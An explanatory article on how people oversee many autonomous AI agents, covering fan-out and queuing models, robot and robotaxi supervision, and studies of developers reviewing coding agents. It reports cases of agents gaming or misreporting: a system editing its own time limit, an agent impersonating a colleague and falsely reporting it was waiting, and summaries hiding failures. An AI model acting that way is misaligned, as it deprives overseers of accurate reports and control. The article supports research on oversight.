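# Human oversight of many autonomous AI agents and the limits of human attention and judgement

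## What does it mean for people to oversee many AI agents?

Human oversight of AI agents means that one or more people supervise software that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each step. The overseer watches what the agents do, approves or refuses some of it, corrects mistakes and can stop the work. Engineers have studied similar jobs in aviation, nuclear power and factories for decades. They call this supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process from moment to moment while a person occasionally gives it instructions and reads its output. AI agents take on a wider range of tasks than most earlier automation, and a person who has started one can start nine more with little extra effort. A large organisation can have thousands of agents running.

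### Agents, tool calls and subagents

Most AI agents today are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the result, and starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean only that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it. They do not claim that the model has humanlike understanding or intent.

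The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the inputs for it, such as a command to run or a file to change. The software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model as new text. The harness can also hold a call until a person approves it. Much of what an overseer can approve, refuse, watch or look up later is therefore a tool call or its result.

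An agent can start another agent with a tool call, which is how one request turns into many agents. For example, a programmer at a firm with an online shop has ten jobs to do on the shop's software. At one o'clock she sends a coding agent a single request to run a separate agent on each job, and she plans to collect the results at five. The main agent makes ten tool calls, and each one starts a subagent.

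In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent has no access to the conversation so far and works from a message that the main agent writes for it. Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. The default settings allow twenty to run at once in a session and put no limit on the total. A programmer who asks for ten agents may therefore end up with twenty running at once, each working from a task description that another agent wrote.

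### Four points at which a person can act

One of the ten agents is working to make the customer database faster. In the afternoon, it makes a plan to delete every account that nobody has used for three years, because a smaller table is quicker to search. The programmer has four chances to affect what happens next.

She first exercises oversight before one o'clock, when she sets the tasks and permissions. She can give the agent a copy of the database to work on, withhold a tool, or block certain commands. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks a command applies to the main agent and its subagents, so she can set it once for the whole afternoon, however many agents are running. But she has to foresee which actions to block. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to be flexible, and nobody can list all their possible sequences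 of actions in advance. A programmer who had never thought of deletion as a way to speed up a database would not have blocked it.

She can also approve single actions. The harness stops before running the delete command and shows her an approval prompt, where she can allow or refuse that one action. This arrangement is called having a human in the loop, though some writers, including Mitchell and colleagues, also use the phrase for people who give feedback or label data. Claude Code shows the subagents' prompts together in the main session, each labelled with the subagent's name, and the programmer can refuse one call without stopping the subagent. If she grants a permission for the rest of the session, however, it applies to every agent, even if she meant it for only one.

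With a human on the loop, the agents act without waiting for her approval, while she watches and can interrupt them. Claude Code shows her a panel of running subagents, and she can open any subagent's transcript, type a correction or stop the subagent. This avoids delays, but a delete command may take less than a second, so to stop it she would need to have the right transcript open just before it ran.

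After five o'clock, she can audit the agents' work by reading their transcripts and the changes they made. In software, changes often arrive as pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody normally reviews before merging. Code changes are easy to reverse, but she can restore the deleted accounts only if somebody kept a backup, and she can't recall an email that has reached a customer. Auditing also depends on records, and Claude Code deletes subagents' transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

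She can use what she learns from the audit to adjust the next day's permissions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look across many tasks and then redesign or retrain the system. They think real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and that such systems might also need guardrails before deployment. If they are right, much of the oversight has to come from setting permissions beforehand and auditing afterwards, rather than from approving and watching.

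### Misses, false alarms and oversight capacity

A check can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful action or faulty piece of work that the check lets through. A false alarm is a harmless action that it stops or flags. The number of each that a reviewer produces depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of checked items that are harmful or faulty.

It also depends on how well the reviewer can tell harmful from harmless and how suspicious she must be before she says stop. These are easy to confuse, but signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence, measures them separately. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of two imaginary people taking a memory test. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise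 half of the new ones. Under the theory's standard assumptions, their memories are equally good, but the second person says yes on weaker evidence.

Suppose these two people review the ten agents, and each agent makes one tool call a minute. Of the 2,400 calls made over the four hours, suppose 12 would do harm, a base rate of 0.5 per cent. The first reviewer stops 10 of the 12, along with some 380 harmless calls, so about one in forty of her interventions prevents harm. The second stops practically all of the 12, but also nearly 1,200 harmless calls. The two are equally good at telling harmful calls from harmless ones, but the first has a higher threshold for stopping a call. Instructions, incentives and hurry can all shift this threshold, and a programmer who wants her results by five has a reason to set it high.

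Both reviewers would have six seconds for each call. If a careful check takes a minute, the programmer can check 240 calls in the afternoon, which is the output of one agent, and only if she does nothing else. This is her oversight capacity, the amount of agent activity she can check carefully in the time she has. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes her job as changing from giving commands to allocating attention: she has to choose which agents deserve scrutiny, and she needs rules for when an agent should pause and send a decision to a person, which is called escalation.

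### Attention and evaluative judgement

Suppose the programmer does catch the delete command in time. She knows it would remove 4,000 accounts that have been idle for three years, but she still has to decide whether that is acceptable. She asked for a faster database. The firm may have promised its customers that it would keep their order history, a privacy policy may call for old data to be deleted, or a colleague may be planning to write to these customers next month. She can't learn any of this from the command itself.

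An overseer therefore needs attention, to notice what happened, and evaluative judgement, to decide whether the outcome is acceptable. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction within monitoring. The relevant facts have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and then interpret them, which means judging how likely and how serious a problem is. They suggest alerts and better displays to help people notice things, and clear standards for what counts as a problem to help people interpret them. In the programmer's case, a red warning on every delete command would help her notice deletions, while a written rule about customer data, or somebody to phone, would help her judge whether they were acceptable.

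*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. This works well when people agree on what is unfair. When they disagree, one person can count stopping the deletion as a success while another counts it as a false alarm. The tally of 12 harmful calls above has the same weakness, because someone first had to decide what counts as harm.

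People can appear to oversee agents while barely checking their work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described continuing to prompt and approve while looking only at surface signs, such as whether the agent had finished or the application ran. They adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, so light checking was not always careless, but some failed to notice when they were checking too little. These self-reports show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

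### Effective and nominal oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), contrasts a symbolic gesture with effective oversight, which has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the aim of reducing risk and derive four conditions for an effective overseer. To reliably avert a risk, a person must have an available action that would avert it (causal power), know of the risk and the action (epistemic access), be able to carry the action out (self-control) and want to do so (fitting intentions). They define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions to a degree that suits the case.

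The argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that considerable empirical research is needed to work out which practical factors affect which condition. Little of that research exists so far. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is limited to frameworks. The four conditions are still useful for understanding how overseeing ten agents affects a person who could have managed one.

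Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, but they count unattractive options, such as a button that halts an entire production line. With one agent, the programmer's stop control is good enough. With ten, one agent can finish the deletion while she is reading about another job, and a control she cannot reach in time gives her no power over that action. She could stop all ten at the first sign of trouble, but that would interrupt nine agents whose work may be sound.

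Overseers have epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. This knowledge need not be perfect, and it can include social and normative knowledge, which evaluative judgement also draws on. When subagents start others in an interactive terminal session of Claude Code, the user receives only the top-level subagent's summary. Even if every summary is accurate, the user can miss a conflict between agents, as when one renames a database column and another writes code that uses the old name. Summaries may also be inaccurate, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

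Showing people more of the agents' reasoning is of limited help. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip it or give up on it because there is too much of it or it takes too long. Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that picks out which outputs a person should review. This would reduce the programmer's reading, but the tool could leave out an output that needed review.

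An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it. This depends on the job as well as on her willpower. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They count such oversight as ineffective whatever the person's character. Ten coding agents can instead tire a person with a long run of prompts that are nearly all harmless. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported paying less attention as the requests became familiar.

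The last condition, fitting intentions, requires that the overseer intend to reduce risk while giving other interests their due weight. An overseer could fail this condition through bad faith, but a conflict of roles is a more likely cause. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the user and the overseer of AI agents are often the same person. Our programmer wants ten jobs finished by five, and she is also the only check on them. Each agent she adds could finish another job, but checking its work would delay that job. She still has some reason to check, since she will probably have to repair whatever breaks. An employer can weaken that reason, for instance by setting productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly,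 which Gaube and colleagues warn about.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If the programmer could not have known about the deletion, or could not have stopped it in time, she is not morally responsible on their account for failing to prevent it, even if she holds an oversight post required by her firm or by a law such as the EU's AI Act. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, and that the overseer can become the scapegoat for failures that began with the designers or the organisation.

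## How many agents can one person supervise?

A programmer who needs a minute to check each tool call can keep up with one busy agent. She can take on more if she leaves each agent alone for a while and comes back when it needs her. Robotics researchers have studied this way of working for more than twenty years. They use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can keep working effectively at once, and they estimate it from two durations.

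### The fan-out model

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring the robot back up to standard. It covers finding out what is wrong and deciding what to do, as well as giving the command. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is IT/(NT + IT). If one robot takes a sixth of her time, she can run six, so fan-out is the inverse of that share:

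Fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the same formula by counting robots. While one robot works unattended, the person has time to deal with NT/IT others, and the "plus one" is the unattended robot.

Suppose each coding agent works well for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of the programmer's time. She deals with the first agent from 1:00 to 1:04, the second from 1:04 to 1:08, and so on. She finishes with the sixth at 1:24, just as the first needs her again, so she can supervise six. The formula gives the same answer, 20/4 + 1 = 6.

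This timetable leaves her without a spare minute all afternoon. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep our programmer busy 67% of the time and five would keep her busy 83% of the time, so by that standard she should run four.

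The timetable also assumes that the agents take turns. In practice two may need her at once, or one may need her without her noticing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT) for both kinds of delay:

Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Two minutes of waiting lowers the programmer's fan-out from six to 20/6 + 1, or about four. Two minutes spent remembering what an agent was doing would lower it just as much, although Cummings and Mitchell count that reorientation as part of interaction time. They offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines someone will manage.

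A high fan-out is not always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich note that an engineer can raise a robot's neglect time just by slowing the robot down, because a slower robot takes longer to get stuck. More elaborate instructions can also lengthen neglect time, but writing them counts as interaction.

### Why queues grow suddenly

Another way to model supervision is to count tasks instead of machines. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes supervision as a flow of tasks through a system, which makes it possible to calculate how long an agent waits for an answer.

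Suppose each agent sends two requests an hour and a person settles 15 an hour. With n agents, 2n requests arrive each hour. Let W be the mean time in hours between a request and its answer. On average, a new request has 2nW unanswered requests ahead of it, because that many arrive while one request waits for its answer. The person must settle these and then the new one, and each takes 1/15 of an hour, or four minutes. So W = (2nW + 1)/15, which rearranges to W = 1/(15 − 2n).

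| Agents | Requests per hour | Share of the person's time | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 27% | 5.5 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 53% | 8.6 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 67% | 12 minutes |
| 6 | 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 7 | 14 | 93% | 60 minutes |
| 8 | 16 | more than 100% | grows without limit |

The fifth agent adds about three minutes to the wait, and the seventh adds forty. Requests come in clusters, and the person can clear a cluster only in the time left over from new requests. With six agents, she can handle three more requests an hour than arrive. With seven, she can handle only one more, so a busy fifteen minutes can still delay agents much later in the day. With eight, the backlog grows by about one request an hour for as long as she keeps going, though over a single afternoon she could easily mistake this for bad luck.

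The fan-out formula gives the same limit. An agent that needs four minutes of attention every half hour has a neglect time of 26 minutes, so the fan-out is 26/4 + 1 = 7.5 agents. The queue gets out of control at that point, so a sensible number of agents is some way below it.

The calculation assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that one person takes them in order without a break. It assumes that the time she needs for each request follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four minutes, so many answers are quick and a few are very slow. It also assumes that agents keep sending requests while they wait, as they might if they can set one question aside and work on another part of the job.

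An agent that stops at an approval prompt sends nothing more until somebody answers, so the queue can never hold more requests than there are agents. If such agents work for half an hour on average between requests, and the other assumptions stay the same, the mean time to an answer is about 10 minutes for eight agents and 20 minutes for twelve. On average, about two of the eight agents are waiting for an answer at any time, compared with nearly five of the twelve. Going from eight agents to twelve therefore gains the programmer little more than one extra agent's worth of work.

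### Experiments with robots and drones

Fan-out varies widely with the machine and the task. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, and gave each person 18 robots. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way round nearby obstacles. With the planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. In the denser mazes, it fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when a lower screen resolution forced people to scroll around. Motivation also mattered. In earlier sessions without prizes, some participants kept only a few robots going, although the videotapes suggested that they could have managed more.

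Olsen and Wood counted robots in motion, which is not the same as measuring work done. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, measured the work done. They gave 12 people teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots and eight minutes to bring objects out of a maze before it "blew up". To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for interpreting a robot's camera images. The number of objects collected rose as teams grew to six robots, then levelled off. People also left more robots behind in the maze when they had six or eight than when they had two or four. When one object was subtracted from the score for each lost robot, people did best with four to six robots.

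Crandall and Cummings then tested whether four published methods could predict this optimum from measurements at one team size. None did so consistently. NT/IT + 1 gave a higher fan-out when it was measured with more robots, because neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots had time to spare and kept redirecting them, while people with eight tended to leave each robot alone until it reached its goal. Including waiting time made the predictions steadier but too low. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the overseer is, so a programmer who measures it with two agents can't rely on that measurement when planning for ten.

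In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed a problem. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions, one requiring seven changes of plan and the other 13. Waiting because of unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in the queue while the operator dealt with another drone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

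When Cummings and Mitchell added these delays to the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The 36% drop was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Putting the operator on the loop in this way did not solve the problem of noticing. Another version warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, and everybody had four drones, so the reductions are calculations from a small sample, not observed limits.

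Switching between machines takes additional time and effort, which are difficult to measure. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance may keep falling after a person turns to it, because she is still working out what state it is in. She therefore has to turn to it before its performance reaches the minimum acceptable level. When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot move more slowly, people kept more of them going, but the estimated effort per interaction was about 40% higher with 4.4 robots in motion than with 1.6. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase to monitoring and context switching, though they inferred the effort from the fan-out formula and did not observe it directly. Crandall and Cummings, by contrast, found that interactions were slightly shorter with eight robots than with two. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements which drone an operator was working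 on, but not when the operator had finished reorienting.

None of these experiments involved coding agents. Robots in a maze are much alike, and an operator can see where each one is by glancing at the map. A programmer supervising ten coding agents may have to recall a different goal and read part of a transcript each time she switches, so the robot results are a poor guide to how much time she would lose.

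One person can command far more machines by giving orders to groups. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. At a US Army training site, two trained commanders took shifts directing a swarm of ground robots and small drones, some of them virtual. The commander loaded a prepared mission plan and issued tactics such as watching a building from all sides. Software then chose which robots to send, and the robots found their own way and could swap places when a battery ran low. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload 12,181 times, and 3.2% of those estimates were in the overload range.

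The result comes from two members of the team that built the system, so it shows that such command is possible, but not how well most people would do it. It also measures something different from the maze experiments, because the commander supervised a handful of group tasks, each involving many robots. A programmer might likewise supervise a hundred subagents through one main agent, but she would rely on the main agent to notice when a subagent went wrong.

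### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies already run fleets with many vehicles per overseer. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, although some cars may be parked or charging at any moment.

In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, Waymo says that its assistants respond to requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice. They therefore do not watch 43 cars each, and they do not steer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Waymo includes this team in the 70.

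Comparing this with the fan-out model requires knowing how often the cars ask for help and how long an answer takes. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their cars ask for help, and none of them disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's other figures allow a rough upper bound. Seventy assistants on duty at all times work a combined 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per assistant-hour. If a request took two minutes and assistants were busy 70% of the time, each could handle 21 requests an hour, or about two for every three rides. The real number could be far lower, since a company has good reason to keep assistants free so that cars don't block roads while waiting for help.

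The ratio also depends on the cars and where they drive. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 cars per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier. Its rival Pony AI had 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had only three cars per operator. People's capacity for attention can't have quadrupled in a year, so WeRide's increase must come mostly from the cars, the operators' tools or how the company organised the work.

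### Where the model fails for software agents

A software agent that can work for hours does not necessarily have a long neglect time or allow a high fan-out. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), Help Net Security reports that over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. An overseer who starts several such agents and leaves for the day should therefore expect some of them to need her before they finish. Neglect time can't be calculated from this figure, because it doesn't show how many interventions each task needed and leaves out tasks that failed.

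Even an agent that never needs help produces work that somebody has to understand. When a robot has carried an object out of a maze, the overseer can see that it has finished and give it a new command. A coding agent leaves changes to a program that she has to read, and more work usually means more changes. Suppose that each hour of an agent's work takes 12 minutes to review. An agent that runs for one hour then has a fan-out of 60/12 + 1, or six. An agent that runs for ten hours needs two hours of review, so its fan-out is 600/120 + 1, which is still six. Greater autonomy helps the overseer only if review time grows more slowly than the work. If she starts more agents than she can review, work piles up or is accepted without review.

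The simple formula also requires the machines to be independent. Crandall and colleagues define this to mean that one robot can't do another's job and that its performance doesn't depend on the others. Ten agents changing the same program are not independent, because one agent's change can break another's work. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Most pairs will never conflict, but the overseer has to know which ones might, and she can't find out by looking at each agent separately. The time she spends interacting with each agent is therefore likely to rise with the number of agents, but the formula treats it as fixed.

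Neglect time is also an average over similar tasks. A robot in a maze keeps meeting the same kinds of obstacle, so its average in one maze helps predict its average in the next. Nobody can list an AI agent's possible actions in advance, so an agent that ran safely for an hour on nine jobs may do something unexpected on the tenth.

The hardest problem for the model is an error that gives no signal. In Crandall and Cummings' maze, a warning appeared next to each robot that had arrived, found an object or needed to leave. If there was no warning, the operator could assume that the robot was making progress. Software agents can report that they have stopped or that a test has failed, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working and report success. Olsen and Goodrich give a simple example of this difficulty, in which a robot heads quickly towards its target but into a dead end.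 Judged by its speed, it is doing well, but it will have to come all the way back. In a simulation, the researchers know when performance has dropped, so they can time how long the operator takes to notice. The programmer has no such record. If she instead counts the minutes until an agent next asks for her attention, an agent that never reports its mistakes will seem to have a very long neglect time, and she will conclude from the formula that she can supervise more agents.

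## How do people and organisations divide the work of supervision?

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on what she checks and when. The programmer with ten coding agents could read every command before it runs, or she could let the agents work overnight and read ten summaries in the morning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has, rather than treating it as an inevitable result of greater capability. The same agent can therefore work under any of the arrangements below, and people often combine several.

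| Arrangement | What the person sees | When she can act | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One proposed tool call | Before it runs | How it fits with earlier and later calls |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent proposes | Before the work starts | Whether the agent keeps to the plan |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | A running log of actions | While the agent works | Agents whose logs she doesn't have open |
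| Reviewing finished work | The result, and the records if she opens them | After the work is done | Steps that leave no trace in the result |
| Supervising through a lead agent | The lead agent's summary | When it reports or asks | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| Working in shifts | Open requests and notes from the last shift | During her own shift | Earlier decisions that nobody wrote down |

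Two studies describe how people work under these arrangements. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* is based on interviews that Microsoft researchers held with 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, in July and August 2025. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Passi worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

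### Approving actions and plans

A programmer who approves each of an agent's actions sees the commands one at a time. Suppose the agent exports the customer table to a file, compresses the file, and an hour later asks to upload it to an outside server to test a backup service. The last prompt shows only a file name and an address. To realise that the upload contains customer data, she would have to remember what went into the file after answering prompts from nine other agents.

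The number of actions also makes this arrangement hard to keep up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each user message set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in records from GitHub Copilot, another coding agent. The 13 million sessions in their June 2026 sample averaged about 59 model calls each, with nearly one tool execution per call.

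Agents in other settings may work for shorter periods at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. Among companies that build on Anthropic's models, however, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none.

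A person who approves a plan makes one decision instead of dozens. The developers in the interviews often drafted the plan together with the agent and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One sometimes wrote the most important code before handing over the rest. Another had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make a technical decision in one part and a conflicting one in another hours later. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

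It is hard to know how much detail a plan needs. One developer gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write code that goes from X to T to Y, when the developer also wanted a setting for how long to stop. The biologists had a similar difficulty when they wrote tasks for agents. A sparse prompt left the agent to work out the method, but in writing a detailed one the biologists could end up doing much of the scientific thinking themselves. In one small trial, the detailed prompt led to slightly better results but made the agent cost more to run.

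A good plan can also give false confidence. In the interview study, five developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, one of whom did not care what happened between the plan and the result. But an agent can depart from its plan, and may be able to change the limits people set for it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 case in which the company Sakana AI was testing a system that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

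### Watching agents at work

The developers rarely watched their agents work, and most never set out to read the agents' reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agents finished them quickly. When developers noticed trouble during a run, they relied on indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. One developer had found that after half an hour or an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

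Developers could not always correct the problems they noticed. One found that correcting an agent did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If our programmer interrupts an agent at four o'clock, she may lose everything it has done since one o'clock.

A mistake can also take a long time to cause visible trouble. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading closely might have done so, but only by recognising the one line that mattered. Claude annotated the runs, and the sample contained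 only failures, so these figures don't show how often a human supervisor would catch an error in ordinary work.

A good display can make such evidence easier to spot. Ryo, the lead researcher on the biology project, showed Passi and Singh a plot of the positions of a fruit fly's front legs. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis, and Ryo can see that without reading any code.

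But he also described an error that the plot would not reveal. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. Ryo's plot suggests what a useful live display might contain, but the laboratory's team examines runs afterwards, so the plot is not evidence that anyone has caught an error with a live display while an agent was working.

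### Reviewing finished work

The developers talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other kind of oversight. How closely they read depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues would rely on that developer's exact understanding of the code when making decisions. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was content to let the agent "run wild".

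An agent's code is harder for a programmer to check than her own, because she has not worked through the problem herself. One developer had to spend quite a while understanding the code before making a change as small as a font size. The programmer must also review each correction, because the agent may change other parts of the program while fixing a fault. If she gives agents ten jobs and finds one fault in each, she has at least twenty reviews to do.

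To cope, developers skimmed the changes, relied on test results, and tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when the answers were similar, although both agents could misread a prompt in the same way.

A correct result can hide a faulty method, as it did in the biology laboratory when an agent compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the error only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer. With a different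 group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong result.

Checking how agents reached an answer takes time, even for a simple question. Passi and Singh describe Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words in total, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

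The interview researchers regard the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work rather than laziness. This is a fair explanation of why people take them, but nobody independently checked the developers' reviews, so it is unclear how many faults they missed. The developers were also experienced, mostly worked at well-funded companies, and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Shortcuts are probably riskier for less experienced people and for longer tasks.

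### Supervising through a lead agent or in shifts

A programmer who supervises through a lead agent depends on that agent's final report, but sometimes the software running the agents produces the report instead. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent directs four others. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter had shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued its own final answer. Someone who read only that answer could easily have mistaken it for the agents' conclusion.

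Progress reports can mislead even when nothing crashes. Wang and colleagues describe another run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who saw only those reports would have concluded that Alex was slow to answer.

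Agents that run overnight may need somebody to take over from the person who started them. Waymo already has remote assistants on duty at all hours, but none of the studies of software agents described here followed a team through a change of shift. Suppose the programmer hands her ten agents to a colleague at five, and at six an agent asks to change the orders table. The colleague sees the request, but he doesn't know that she promised the accounts department she would leave that table alone. If she had earlier granted a permission for the whole session, the agents won't ask him before taking the actions it covers. A handover note could cover both points if she remembers to include them.

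Supervisors need the authority to act on what they see. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records or require a rerun. They also want employers to recognise supervision as part of the job and give people time for it, instead of adding it to an already full workload.

### Automatic approval and interruption

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or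 is interrupted by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring. The Decoder instead emphasised that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

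Some of the rise would occur even if people paid no more attention. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but those who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and these would need more human input. The study's figures on experience come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

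Because turns vary in length, it also matters whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. In Anthropic's later analysis, each prompt set off about five actions in sessions with apparent novices and about twelve in sessions with apparent experts. If novices interrupted 5% of turns and experts 9%, experts would interrupt more often per turn but less often per action, once every 133 actions compared with once every 100 for novices. This calculation is only an illustration, because one study sorts people by how many sessions they have had and the other by how well they seem to know the task.

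Most interruptions have no obvious connection with safety either. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but Anthropic didn't categorise these separately. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, but this helps only if it can detect when it needs to ask.

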